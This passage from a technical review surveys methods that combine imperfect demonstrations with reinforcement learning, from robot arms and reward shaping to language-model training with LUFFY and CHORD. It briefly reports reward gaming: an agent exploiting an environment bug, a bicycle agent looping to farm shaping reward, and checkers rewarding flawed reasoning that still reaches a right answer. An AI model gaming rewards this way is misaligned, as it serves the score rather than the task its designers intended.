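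Another network outputs a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda(s)$ for each state. Training raises the multiplier where the agent exceeds its limit and lowers it where the agent is inside. The actor then minimizes

$$\frac{1}{1+\lambda(s)}\left[-Q(s,\pi(s)) + \lambda(s)\,\|\pi(s) - \beta(s)\|^2\right]$$

When $\lambda(s)$ is 0, only the critic's value matters. When it is 1, the two terms have equal coefficients, and when it is very large, the agent copies the person. The division keeps large multipliers from producing huge updates. For the same reason, the multiplier network learns at a hundredth of the speed of the other networks.

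On a cabinet-opening task, the average multiplier quickly rose above 1 and later settled at about 0.3, which gives the critic's term a coefficient of 0.77 and the imitation term 0.23. The human actions therefore still had some influence late in training, whereas a satisfied constraint would ideally have none.

### Results on real robots

Zhao and colleagues compared SiLRI with three other methods on eight tasks, using two kinds of robot arm. The agent received 10 points for success and lost 0.05 at each step without success. HIL-SERL uses reinforcement learning on human and robot data, without an imitation loss. ConRFT fine-tunes a pre-trained robot model with both reinforcement learning and an imitation loss, and keeps the weight of the imitation loss at 0.5 during practice on the robot. HG-DAgger only imitates the recorded demonstrations and later corrections.

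SiLRI reached a 90% success rate in at most half the time HIL-SERL needed, saving 18 minutes. HG-DAgger was the best method for the first ten minutes but later fell behind. On the knot task, its success rate fell to 40% as the operator added more imperfect corrections, while SiLRI reached a stable 100% after an hour. SiLRI also inserted a USB plug and closed a bin in fewer steps than the human operators.

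In the final tests, each method had 15 attempts per task in normal conditions and 15 in which someone moved the object partway through. Each table cell gives the success rate in normal conditions, then with the disturbance.

| Method | Close a bin | Push a block | Hang a knot | Pick up a spoon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 93%, 7% | 53%, 27% | 53%, 27% | 87%, 27% |
| HIL-SERL | 93%, 33% | 27%, 20% | 0%, 0% | 47%, 27% |
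| ConRFT | 100%, 47% | 47%, 27% | 0%, 0% | 87%, 60% |
| SiLRI | 100%, 93% | 67%, 47% | 100%, 53% | 87%, 80% |

With 15 attempts, a gap such as 67% against 53% amounts to two successes and could easily be chance. The differences on the knot task and under disturbance are much larger. When SiLRI failed to hang a knot that someone had moved, it was mainly because the gripper didn't close, and the gripper was the only part of the robot that SiLRI trained by imitation alone.

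The large workspace made training harder for the two competing reinforcement learning methods. Their developers had tested them in smaller workspaces, and Zhao and colleagues say that both need tight limits on the robot's movement to train efficiently. SiLRI needs such limits mainly for safety, because its imitation loss already keeps the robot near sensible movements. The results show that SiLRI performs better in a large workspace, but not that its advantage would be as large in a small one.

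On the bin task, they also removed parts of the algorithm. Without the critic's term, performance dropped sharply. Without the imitation term, the agent eventually did about as well but took 13 minutes longer, so human guidance mostly saved time. With a constant multiplier of 0.5, the agent at first learned as quickly as with the full method, then got worse as imperfect corrections accumulated. This is good evidence for adjusting the weight during training, but not for adjusting it state by state, because they didn't test a decaying weight or a single adjustable multiplier for all states.

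Zhao and colleagues also compared a skilled operator, who needed 99 steps on average to push a block into place, with an unskilled one, who needed 125. In the last ten minutes of an hour of training, SiLRI's success rate averaged about 74% across the two operators and was fairly steady. HG-DAgger averaged 63% at the end, with a much wider spread.

SiLRI's limit is designed for the errors of unskilled operators, which tend to vary. Habitual errors are harder for it to handle, as they are for DQfD. If every operator steers the same wrong way, the spread of their actions is close to zero, so the limit is at its tightest and the multiplier rises whenever the agent tries something better. SiLRI may also loosen its limit when every recorded action was good, because operators can vary at a stage where several movements work equally well.

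## Using demonstrations without changing which policy is best

Decaying weights and constraints work only if the designer picks a suitable schedule or tolerance, and a poor choice keeps the agent too close to its teacher's behavior. Some methods avoid that choice because the final policy gets no net reward for resembling the teacher. They use demonstrations only to set the agent's initial estimates and influence what experience it trains on, or to add rewards that cancel out over an episode.

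### A bonus that reverses the order of two routes

Suppose an agent can reach a goal in 6 steps, but its teacher demonstrates a separate route that takes 10. The only reward is 1, given for the step that reaches the goal, and the discount factor is 0.95. The short route returns $0.95^5 \approx 0.77$ and the demonstrated route returns $0.95^9 \approx 0.63$.

An obvious way to use the demonstration is to add a bonus of 0.05 for every demonstrated step. The discounted bonuses on the longer route add up to 0.40, which raises its return to 1.03. The short route contains no demonstrated steps and stays at 0.77, so the longer route becomes the best policy. Any bonus above about 0.018 has this effect. More training won't help, because the agent is correctly solving a task that the designer didn't intend.

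With a larger bonus, an agent can even earn more by never finishing. If the bonus is 0.15 per demonstrated step, an agent on the last square before the goal earns 1.15 by finishing. If it instead keeps stepping back and retaking the previous demonstrated step forever, it earns 1.46. Similarly, an agent learning to ride a bicycle received extra reward for progress towards its goal, and it learned to ride in a loop to collect that reward repeatedly.

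### Rewards that cancel out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced well-known faults of this kind to the form of the extra reward and proved that another form is safe. The designer assigns each state a number, its *potential* $\Phi(s)$, and adds the discounted change in potential to the reward for each step:

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

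This is *potential-based shaping*. Under standard conditions, any policy that is optimal with the added reward is also optimal without it. Over an episode of $T$ steps, the added rewards come to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The potential of each state in between is added when the agent arrives and subtracted when it leaves, with the same discount factor, so the two terms cancel. If the potential is zero wherever an episode ends, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. The return of every route from the same start therefore changes by the same amount.

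For example, suppose the potential is 0.5 at the start, 1 on the other squares of the demonstrated route, and 0 everywhere else. The first step along the demonstrated route earns 0.45, while the first step along the short route loses 0.5. This strongly encourages the agent to follow the demonstration, but each of the next eight demonstrated steps loses 0.05, and the last one loses 1.

| Reward | 6-step route | Demonstrated 10-step route |
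|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| With a bonus of 0.05 per demonstrated step | 0.77 | 1.03 |
| With potential-based shaping | 0.27 | 0.13 |

Potentials cannot reverse the order as long as they are zero at every state where an episode can end. If the agent could end the episode after two steps on a square with a potential of 1, it would get $0.95^2 - 0.5 \approx 0.40$, more than the 0.27 it gets for reaching the goal by the short route.

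*Calculus on MDPs* (2022) credits Ng and colleagues with showing that potential-based shaping is also the only additive change to a reward that preserves the optimal policies in every environment. Other bonuses may preserve them in a particular environment, but the designer would have to check.

### Building the potential from demonstrations

Ng and colleagues left the choice of potential to the designer. Brys, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2015), in *Reinforcement Learning from Demonstration through Shaping*, computed it from recordings. Their potential depends on the action as well as the state, and it is high when the teacher took that action in a similar state:

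$$\Phi_D(s,a) = \max_{(s_d,\,a)} \exp\left(-\frac{\|s - s_d\|^2}{2\sigma}\right)$$

The maximum runs over the demonstrated steps with the same action $a$. With every state variable scaled between 0 and 1 and $\sigma = 0.2$, an action has a potential of 1 in the state where the teacher took it, 0.80 at a distance of 0.3 from that state, and 0.08 at a distance of 1. An action the teacher never took has a potential of zero everywhere.

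If the potential also depends on the action, shaping can change which action looks best, because the sum over an episode leaves $-\Phi_D(s_0,a_0)$, which depends on the first action. For example, if the teacher's action has a true value of 0.77 and a potential of 1, and another action has a true value of 0.63 and a potential of 0, their shaped values are −0.23 and 0.63, so the worse action ranks higher. An agent that learns from these shaped rewards therefore has to add the potentials back when it compares actions.

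A simpler option is to leave the rewards alone and use the potentials as the initial Q-values. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that the two methods are equivalent when the potentials depend only on the state. Suppose one Q-learning agent receives shaping rewards and another doesn't, but starts with Q-values that are higher by $\Phi(s)$. The term $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ enters the first agent's TD error through the reward and the second agent's through its Q-values, so the two agents make identical updates given the same experience. They also choose actions with the same probabilities under all the usual action-selection rules, because adding the same number to the value of every action in a state doesn't change the differences between those values.

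The proof also shows why shaping has no lasting effect. Shaping acts only as a starting estimate, which Q-learning corrects as it receives rewards.

Brys and colleagues tested their potential on Cart Pole and a version of Super Mario Bros. They compared it with HAT, which first fits a simple classifier to the demonstrations and then gives a higher starting value to the actions the classifier recommends. On Cart Pole, with 128 demonstrated steps from a near-optimal teacher, the shaped agent learned much faster than an agent without demonstrations and did better than HAT. With the longest demonstrations, up to 4,096 steps, HAT did better than shaping.

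This is probably because the potential takes a maximum, so an action the teacher took once by accident counts as much as one it took a hundred times. The teacher made 5% of its moves at random, so a longer recording contains more accidents. Brys and colleagues note that the classifier smooths them out. In *Reward Shaping by Demonstration*, Suay, Brys and colleagues (2015) similarly found that the Gaussian potential sped up learning, but that shaping based on a reward inferred from the demonstrations could be more resilient when the demonstrations were bad.

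In Mario, single demonstrations came from four kinds of teacher. Their average scores ranged from 962 points for a partly trained agent to 2,619 for a near-optimal one, with a human averaging 1,924. With each kind of teacher, the agent that started from the potential did at least as well as the alternatives, both during training and after 1,000 episodes. With the worst teacher, it also learned much faster than plain reinforcement learning.

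The method still needs tuning. Brys and colleagues chose their settings by hand after preliminary experiments. On Cart Pole, the best version used the potential as both a starting value and a shaping reward, but in Mario, using the potential only as a starting value worked better.

### Starting every action at the same value

A potential that includes the action makes the agent initially prefer the teacher's actions. *Reinforcement Learning from LLM-Generated (Suboptimal) Demonstrations* (Kadkol and Wong, 2026) removes that preference and keeps only the information about which states are promising. The teacher is a short program that a language model writes from a description of the task. Such programs cost almost nothing to generate but often make mistakes, such as walking in circles.

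Their *value warm start* begins by running the program for 200 episodes, including the failures, and training a network to clone its actions. The clone sees only what the learning agent will see, whereas the program can read the full state of the environment. The clone then acts for another 200 episodes, and a critic learns to predict the return that followed each observation. Finally, the researchers copy this critic into the Q-network so that every action starts at the same value:

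$$Q(o,a) = V(o) \quad \text{for every action } a$$

Here $o$ is the agent's observation. If the values were stored in a table, this would be exactly Wiewiora's initialization, with the clone's value as the potential. Kadkol and Wong use a neural network, where updating the value of one state also changes the values of others, so the equivalence is only approximate.

The agent then trains with deep Q-learning. At first, it makes a quarter of its moves at random and a quarter on the program's advice. Both shares fall to 2.5% over the first fifth of training.

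The main experiment used a small grid world in which the agent must fetch a key, unlock a door, put the key down and pick up a box in the next room. It receives a reward only for completing the task. Kadkol and Wong started with a program that solved the task perfectly and divided its behaviour into eight sub-skills. They replaced five of these with random actions, one at a time and in every possible pair, with five runs of each version. Since nothing else changed, they could trace any effect on learning to particular faults.

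| Sub-skill replaced by random actions | Teacher's return | Agent with value warm start |
|---|---|---|
| Opening the door | about 0.88 | about 0.9 within 500,000 steps |
| Picking up the key | about 0.88 | about 0.9 within 500,000 steps |
| Walking to the door | about 0.56 | similar, after a short delay |
| Finding the box | about 0.2 | similar, but only near the end of training |

An agent without help stayed near zero throughout. The last two rows are the most relevant to suboptimal demonstrations because they show the agent clearly outperforming its teacher. The location of the fault also made a large difference, since random moves next to a door soon open it, but an agent moving at random seldom finds the box. When the teacher had two faults, most agents still reached a high return within 1 to 1.5 million steps. The slowest, whose teacher could neither walk to the door nor find the box,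 levelled off at about 0.6, and its results varied widely between runs.

Kadkol and Wong also tried an ordinary warm start with the same faulty teachers, training the Q-network on successful demonstrations with TD losses. These agents began well because they copied the teacher. Their returns then collapsed to nearly zero between 500,000 and 1 million steps, and with one fault they recovered only to between 0.4 and 0.7 by the end of the run at 2 million steps. Kadkol and Wong think new experience overwrote the copied behaviour before the agent had learned to compensate for the missing skill. The loss of advice may also have contributed, since the share of advised moves reached its minimum at 400,000 steps, shortly before the collapse. But agents with the value warm start lost the advice on the same schedule and did not collapse.

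The comparison between the two warm starts is better evidence for the method than the comparison with the unaided agent, which had neither the starting values nor the advice that both warm-started agents received while exploring. Kadkol and Wong report no run with advice and an untrained network, which would show how much the starting values contribute. The faults they studied were also random, and so probably easier to overcome than a consistent habit.

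### Demonstrations as replay data only

The simplest way to avoid a lasting bias toward the demonstrated actions is to use the demonstrations only as replay data. In the two-action problem, nothing then pushes the agent away from the better action, but it may be slow to discover that action. If half of each batch is demonstrations and 1% of the agent's moves are random, the better action makes up only 0.25% of the samples.

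Plain Q-learning does badly on demonstrations alone, so these methods depend on the agent's own experience. Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2019), in *Making Efficient Use of Demonstrations to Solve Hard Exploration Problems*, trained an agent, R2D3, on both at once. R2D3 keeps the two in separate buffers and draws each item in a training batch from the demonstration buffer with a fixed probability, the *demo ratio*.

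The eight test tasks took place in a simulated 3D world whose layout, shapes and colours changed in every episode, so copying a recorded sequence of moves would not work. In one task, the agent had to find a bat, knock a ball off a stand, carry the ball to a sensor that opened a door, and collect an apple in the next room. R2D3 solved several of the tasks, including some in which the comparison methods never succeeded in tens of billions of steps.

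The demo ratio had a large effect, and the best value was very small but not zero. Gulcehre and colleagues conclude from the agents' behaviour that the demonstrations mainly guided exploration. A few recorded successes raise the estimated value of the states along the way, so the agent heads for those states and gathers its own data there. Some agents outperformed the demonstrators. In one task, the agent exploited a bug in the environment, although every demonstrator had completed the task as intended.

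One comparison agent is called DQfD, but it is R2D3 without a memory and has no margin loss. Its failures are therefore not evidence that a margin loss would have done worse.

Ball, Smith and colleagues (2023) used a very different ratio in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data*. Their algorithm, RLPD, draws half of every batch from earlier data and half from the agent's own experience, with no pre-training or imitation loss. Simply adding old data to a standard actor-critic algorithm worked poorly, because the critic's estimates for untried actions sometimes grew without limit.

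Their remedy was *layer normalization*, which rescales the signals inside the critic to a fixed size before its last layer. If $\psi$ is the rescaled signal and $w$ the weights of the last layer, then

$$|Q(s,a)| \leq \|w\|\,\|\psi(s,a)\| \leq \|w\|$$

so an unfamiliar action can't receive an arbitrarily high value. Unlike the penalty in CQL, the bound applies equally to the teacher's actions and to all others, so the agent remains free to try something new. Ball and colleagues also used a large set of critics and many updates per step, so that rewards in the old data reach earlier states sooner.

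RLPD performed up to 2.5 times as well as earlier methods on standard tests, using data that ranged from a few expert demonstrations to large collections of suboptimal attempts. *SERL* (2024), a software package for training real robots, uses RLPD as its core algorithm, partly because the algorithm is simple to debug.

The two ratios are hard to reconcile. R2D3 faced a new layout in every episode, so a few demonstrations covered little of what it encountered, and training heavily on them may have encouraged overfitting. RLPD often had far more data, and its normalization limits the damage from poor estimates. Neither study tested the other's tasks, so a designer should treat the ratio as a setting to tune.

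Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning*, vary the teacher's share during training instead of fixing it. Their recordings contain only the states that the teacher passed through. The agent infers each missing action by finding a similar transition in its own experience, then trains on

$$L = c\,L_{teacher} + (1 - c)\,L_{agent}$$

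where both terms are TD losses. The weight $c$ rises with the critic's preference for the teacher's action over the agent's. It stays low where the critic has had little training or the inferred action is doubtful. In tests on the game Space Invaders, $c$ rose for 1.5 million steps, held steady for another million, and fell almost to zero by 5 million.

The teachers were agents whose training the researchers had stopped early. On four of five simplified Atari games, the learner scored 24% to 130% higher than deep Q-learning without a teacher. In the three games where the researchers compared it with pure imitation methods, only the learner beat the teacher by a large margin. In Space Invaders, where the teacher scored 95, the learner reached 115 with 15,000 recorded transitions, 170 with 30,000 and 186 with 100,000. More recordings from equally mediocre teachers helped, presumably because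 they covered more situations.

Unlike shaping, this method does not guarantee that the best policy stays the same. The recordings contain no rewards, so the teacher's loss uses the reward that the agent received for its own action in a similar state. If the two actions earn different rewards, the loss credits the teacher's action with the wrong one. This error matters less as $c$ falls, but the scores are the only evidence that $c$ falls soon enough.

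### What an unchanged optimum leaves open

Ng and colleagues' theorem concerns which policy is best and does not guarantee that an agent will find it. Brys and colleagues' Mario agent saw only part of the game's state, which violates the conditions for the usual convergence proofs. No such proof exists for neural networks like those in R2D3 and RLPD.

Starting values can also steer exploration the wrong way. In the two-route example, suppose a critic has learned exactly how well the teacher's clone would do from every square. Suppose also that the clone, if placed on the short route, would walk back and go the long way. Both routes start from a square with a value of 0.63. One step along the short route, the value is 0.60, because the clone has 11 steps to go. One step from the goal, it is 0.49, although the true value is 1. Because the estimates keep falling along the better route, an agent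 that rarely makes random moves may never reach its end.

Wiewiora warns that in tasks where the agent has to reach a goal, starting values that are too low can make the time to find it grow exponentially with the size of the problem. High starting values avoid this in deterministic environments, because every action looks better than it is until the agent tries it. Adding 1 to the value of every square except the goal would leave the best policy unchanged and lead the agent to try the short route. But the agent would also try everything else, which is slow in a large environment and loses much of the benefit of having a teacher.

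For the key-and-box task, Kadkol and Wong wrote a program that gave poor guidance. It reacted only to the square directly ahead and might try the door before fetching the key. With an ordinary warm start from this program, the agent's return levelled off near 0.1, while agents with better programs started at 0.3 to 0.4 and kept improving. On two simpler tasks, the quality of the program mainly affected early learning.

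Guidance can also be too weak. The agents trained on demonstrations without an imitation loss failed to stack four blocks or hang the knot.

Preserving the optimal policy also doesn't help when the reward is wrong, as R2D3's exploit shows. A designer who cares how the agent does the task, and not only how much reward it earns, has to restrict the agent. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Human-Like RL Agents through Trajectory Optimization with Action Quantization*, restrict its actions. They compress 25 human demonstrations per task into a limited set of short movement sequences, and the agent can only choose among these. RLPD is one of the algorithms they train this way. On four simulated hand tasks, the restricted agents moved much more like people, and human judges struggled to tell them apart from the recordings. Their success rates on these tasks also rose. But the agent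 can't carry out a better movement that the set doesn't contain, even though its loss has no imitation term.

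## Language models trained on worked solutions and checked answers together

Engineers who train language models to solve maths problems often have both a fixed reward and a set of demonstrations. The model writes several answers to each problem, and a program checks each final answer against the known one, giving a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The demonstrations are worked solutions from a stronger model. *Learning Agentic Policy from Action Guidance* (2026) relates methods that combine the reward and demonstrations to older algorithms such as DQfD, which keep demonstrations in the replay buffer and add an imitation loss.

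The state here is the problem plus the text written so far, and an action is the next *token*, a word or part of a word. *Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) is behaviour cloning applied to the tokens of the worked solution. The reward arrives only at the end, sometimes after thousands of tokens.

### How a worked solution can conflict with the reward

The simplest conflict is a wrong final answer, which the designer can find by running the checker on the demonstrations. Yan, Li and colleagues (2025) did this for their algorithm, LUFFY, in *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance*. They started with 94,000 problems and used solutions written by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. About 45,000 remained after they removed solutions that failed the check or ran past 8,192 tokens.

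A solution with a right answer and poor reasoning passes that check. If two arithmetic slips cancel out, for example, the return is 1 and the demonstration is optimal under the task reward, but a model that copies the method will fail on other problems. *Native Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that training on checked answers reinforces any reasoning that ends in a correct answer.

*Don't Discard Your Rollouts* (2026) describes a 6,945-token answer to a coding problem that gives a correct program and then continues into unrelated code for Android permissions. The checker extracts and runs only the program, whereas SFT would train a student on all the text. Another answer solved the same problem in 114 tokens. *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026) addresses poor reasoning by rewarding individual claims that a program can verify. The model must write its reasoning in a predictable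 format, and the designer needs known facts to check the claims against.

Training on correct, well-reasoned solutions can lower a model's accuracy if they are very unlike the model's own writing. In *On-Policy RL Meets Off-Policy Experts*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which already followed instructions, on solutions by DeepSeek-R1. Its accuracy on a set of maths problems fell for the first few passes through the data, rose above its starting level, then fell again as the model overfitted. DeepSeek-R1's maths solutions averaged 6,132 tokens, while the model's own averaged 659. After one pass through the demonstrations, the model's answers averaged 9,966 tokens, longer than DeepSeek-R1's.

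The student model may also be unable to complete a solution that the teacher would start. *Reward-Aligned Reweighting for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) proves that a small step towards the teacher's choice of next token lowers the expected reward if the teacher tends to prefer tokens from which the student does worse. Suppose a problem has an elegant method, with which the teacher always succeeds, and a laborious one. The student starts each half the time, and completes the elegant method correctly 20% of the time and the laborious one 60%, so it succeeds on 40% of attempts. If imitating the teacher raises the elegant method's share from 50% to 54%, the student's success rate falls to 38.4%.

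### Scoring the demonstration alongside the model's answers

Many of these methods build on *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which has no critic. It samples a group of answers to each problem and judges each answer by comparison with the rest. *Reward-Aligned Distillation* (2026) gives the *group-normalized advantage* of answer $i$ as

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $R_i$ is its reward, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Training raises the probability of the tokens in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative one.

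LUFFY groups one worked solution with seven of the model's own answers, so the demonstration counts as rewarded data, as in NAC. If only the demonstration passes, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the demonstration's advantage is $0.875/0.33 \approx 2.65$.

| Model's own answers that pass | Demonstration | Demonstration's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 7 | passes | 2.65 |
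| 6 of 7 | passes | 0.38 |
| 7 of 7 | passes | 0 |
| 6 of 7 | fails | −1.73 |
| 0 of 7 | fails | 0 |

With group-normalized advantages, a correct demonstration gets the most weight when the model can't solve the problem and none once the model always solves it. A supervised loss with a constant weight would give it the same weight in both cases. Group normalization therefore needs no chosen decay schedule, and the weight can be high for hard problems while it is near zero for easy ones.

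A wrong demonstration gets a negative advantage only if another answer in the group passes. If the model never solves the problem, the demonstration earns the same reward as the other answers and has no effect. That is better than copying it, but the model learns nothing from the problem.

The advantage is a single number for the whole solution. When it is −1.73, training makes the correct steps before the mistake less likely, along with the mistake. An advantage of 2.65 makes everything in a passing solution more likely, including any cancelling errors or stray Android code. The formula therefore helps reduce wrong answers but doesn't measure the quality of the reasoning.

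The published LUFFY runs do not divide by the standard deviation, so the advantages in the first, second and fourth rows become 0.875, 0.125 and −0.75. The correct solution's advantage is still seven times as large when the model fails every attempt as when it succeeds on six of seven.

### What LUFFY adds to the group

Scoring the demonstration in this way did not by itself improve the final model. In Yan and colleagues' experiments, the model trained with reinforcement learning alone averaged 45.5 on six maths benchmarks, while the model trained with a demonstration in each group averaged 44.4. The second model learned faster at first but stopped improving because its answers had become too uniform.

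They trace this to the importance weight on each token, which is the ratio of the student's probability to the teacher's. Yan and colleagues set the teacher's probability to 1 so that they can use existing solutions from a model that splits text into tokens differently. The ratio is then the student's probability $\pi$, so a teacher's token with a 1% probability under the student has almost no effect, even though it may be the step the student needs to learn.

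LUFFY replaces $\pi$ in the objective with

$$f(\pi) = \frac{\pi}{\pi + 0.1}$$

This function rises steeply for unlikely tokens and flattens for likely ones, so the model learns more from unfamiliar steps. The change raised the average to 47.8. Removing the usual *clipping*, which limits how far one update can change a token's probability, raised it to 50.1. Neither change helped when Yan and colleagues applied it to reinforcement learning without demonstrations.

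These runs used Qwen2.5-Math-7B as the base model, and LUFFY beat reinforcement learning alone by 4.6 points. The paper's headline gain of 6.4 points is over the best of several earlier models that other groups trained on other data. On the same benchmarks, LUFFY beat reinforcement learning alone by 8.0 points with a smaller model, 5.5 with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 3.6 with Llama-3.1-8B.

When the Llama model was trained on a harder set of problems with reinforcement learning alone, its reward collapsed to zero. This happened because when every answer in a group fails, all the advantages are zero and the group provides no training signal. LUFFY's reward kept rising because each of those groups still contained a worked solution that passed.

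For comparison, Yan and colleagues added an ordinary supervised loss on one worked solution to reinforcement learning on seven answers. This model averaged 40.1, 5.4 points below reinforcement learning alone. Its answers soon grew longer than the demonstrations. All the demonstrated answers had passed the checker, so wrong answers probably don't explain the lower score. More likely, the supervised term kept training the model to imitate the teacher's style while the reward favoured whatever the model could complete correctly.

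### CHORD's global and token-level weights

Zhang and colleagues keep the supervised loss and control its weight. Their framework, CHORD, minimizes

$$(1-\mu)\,L_{GRPO} + \mu\,L_{SFT}$$

In one version, the weight $\mu$ falls from 0.9 to 0.05 over the first 200 steps of training on maths and then stays there. Fixed weights of 0.02, 0.1 and 0.5 all did worse than this schedule, and even the smallest gave no significant improvement over reinforcement learning alone.

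The falling weight still let the model take on the teacher's long-winded style, so a second version fixes $\mu$ at 0.1 and multiplies the loss on each token by

$$\phi = p(1-p)$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the teacher's token. This reduces the loss on tokens that the model already expects and on tokens that it finds very unlikely. The reason for the second reduction is that such tokens can disrupt what the model already does well.

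LUFFY and CHORD therefore treat unfamiliar tokens differently. The table, calculated from the published formulas, shows how strongly each method raises the log-probability of a teacher's token before applying the advantage in LUFFY or $\mu$ in CHORD.

| Model's probability for the token | SFT | LUFFY | CHORD, token weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 1% | 1 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| 10% | 1 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
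| 50% | 1 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 1 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

A token with a probability of 1% has about eight times as much weight in LUFFY as in CHORD. This difference may come from the starting models. Yan and colleagues mainly trained a base model that had no settled way of answering, while Zhang and colleagues wanted to preserve the existing behavior of models that already followed instructions.

Zhang and colleagues also tried giving the most weight to the least likely tokens. Accuracy on problems from the AMC, an American maths competition, fell to 34.4%, compared with 55.0% for reinforcement learning alone in the same set-up. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) similarly found that a teacher's corrections could be right but inefficient to learn from, because the student was so unlikely to write them.

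In the main comparison, the maths model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained on 5,000 demonstrations and 20,000 separate problems for reinforcement learning. The tool-use model was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which had to call the right function with the right inputs. AIME is a harder maths competition, and MMLU-Pro tests general knowledge and reasoning.

| Method | AMC | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MMLU-Pro | Tool use |
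|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning alone | 52.1 | 13.2 | 8.5 | 45.8 | 77.1 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 58.4 | 17.1 | 16.3 | 51.3 | 76.1 |
| LUFFY | 52.8 | 16.6 | 14.3 | 44.0 | 76.1 |
| CHORD, falling weight | 60.8 | 18.1 | 17.9 | 43.3 | 77.6 |
| CHORD, token weights | 62.5 | 18.2 | 17.2 | 56.2 | 78.5 |

The version with token weights beat reinforcement learning alone by 5.0 to 10.4 points on the maths tests but by only 1.4 on tool use. The falling weight lowered the MMLU-Pro score, so imitating maths solutions can reduce a model's general ability.

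Neither of CHORD's weights depends on whether the demonstration is right. A wrong step gets the most weight when the model gives it a probability of about one half. Steps that the model is very unlikely to write have almost no effect, whether they are wrong or brilliant. The demonstrated maths problems were separate from those used for reinforcement learning, so the algorithm never compared a demonstration with the model's own answers to the same problem. Since $\mu$ never reaches zero in either version, the demonstrations keep pulling the model somewhat towards the teacher until training ends.

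*MOER* (2026) compared the demonstration losses of LUFFY, CHORD and Prefix-RFT, which it describes as softened forms of SFT, in one training set-up. LUFFY's loss averaged 48.2 on maths and 58.0 on general tasks, CHORD's 48.9 and 56.5, and Prefix-RFT's 46.9 and 57.1. These gaps are small, so the exact curve of token weights is probably not the most important choice.

Some methods let the checker influence the teacher's guidance. *Verifiable On-Policy Distillation* (2026), by researchers at Stanford and Google DeepMind, uses a teacher that rates possible next tokens in the student's own answers. The paper argues that if the teacher's loss is simply added to the checker's reward, the teacher's guidance doesn't take the checker's results into account. Its method therefore changes how strongly it pushes the student towards the teacher, depending on how well the teacher and checker agree. It beat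 other methods of this type on eight maths benchmarks.

*Right in the Right Way* (2026) uses human demonstrations without a copying loss. A second model learns to tell the student's answers from human ones, and training favours answers that are correct and hard to tell apart from human writing. This lets the designer train for qualities that a checker misses.

### A simpler method with a corrected baseline

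*SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) undercut the case for mixing the two signals. It reported two bugs in widely used training programs, which process each batch in pieces. One bug passed only the first piece's gradients to the optimizer, and the other weighted every piece equally, regardless of its token count. The bugs worsened the results of the SFT runs used for comparison, while the mixed methods ran on different software and were not affected by the more serious bug.

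With both bugs fixed, the standard approach of SFT followed by reinforcement learning scored higher on maths than every mixed method in the study. The results in the table are for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with the same training problems and benchmarks as LUFFY. The first two rows are averages of three runs by Limozin and colleagues, the mixed-method rows are scores reported by each method's developers, and the last row is from Yan and colleagues.

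| Method | Use of demonstrations | Six maths tests | Three other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | first stage only | 57.0 | 59.9 |
| SFT alone | throughout | 52.2 | 52.4 |
| SRFT | supervised loss with an adaptive weight | 53.2 | 62.5 |
| HPT | SFT only if all the model's answers fail | 52.7 | 59.0 |
| Prefix-RFT | model completes the start of a solution | 51.8 | 58.4 |
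| LUFFY | one solution in each group | 50.1 | 57.8 |
| Reinforcement learning alone | none | 45.5 | 57.3 |

When Limozin and colleagues reran LUFFY, it averaged 46.3 on the maths tests, less than a point above the score Yan and colleagues reported for reinforcement learning alone. This was a single run with newer software, so LUFFY's true gain may well be larger, but the gain is less certain than the original paper suggests.

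The gap was wider on Llama-3.1-8B, which was weaker at mathematics to begin with. SFT followed by reinforcement learning averaged 43.7 on five tests, while the best reported average for a mixed method was 21.5. The SFT model earned about 60% of the available reward at the start of reinforcement learning. LUFFY started near zero and improved little, because most answers in its groups failed.

The second stage of the two-stage recipe has no imitation loss, so nothing in its objective keeps the model close to the teacher's solutions. The teacher's style faded in the Qwen model, whose answers shortened from about 5,000 tokens to 3,700 during reinforcement learning.

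CHORD was not among the methods in this comparison. Zhang and colleagues found that CHORD did better than the two-stage recipe, but they trained their SFT models with LLaMA-Factory, one of the affected programs. The more serious bug appears only with certain settings, so it may or may not have affected their comparison. CHORD's gain over reinforcement learning alone doesn't depend on the two-stage results.

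Limozin and colleagues did not try a mixed method on a model that had already gone through proper SFT, and they say that doing so might still help. They trained only on maths, using models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. SRFT still scored higher on the tests outside maths.

### Wrong and weak demonstrations

None of these comparisons tests a mixed loss on wrong demonstrations. Yan and colleagues removed solutions that failed the check, and Limozin and colleagues used the same filtered data. Zhang and colleagues tried a weaker teacher but reported no test with deliberately wrong solutions. The results are therefore much better evidence of how the methods handle an unfamiliar style than of how they handle a teacher's errors.

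The formulas suggest that the methods would differ on problems that the model never solves. On such a problem, a wrong demonstration has an advantage of zero in LUFFY. HPT switches to SFT when all the model's answers fail, so it would copy the wrong solution. CHORD would copy it in part, depending on the probability the model assigned to each token.

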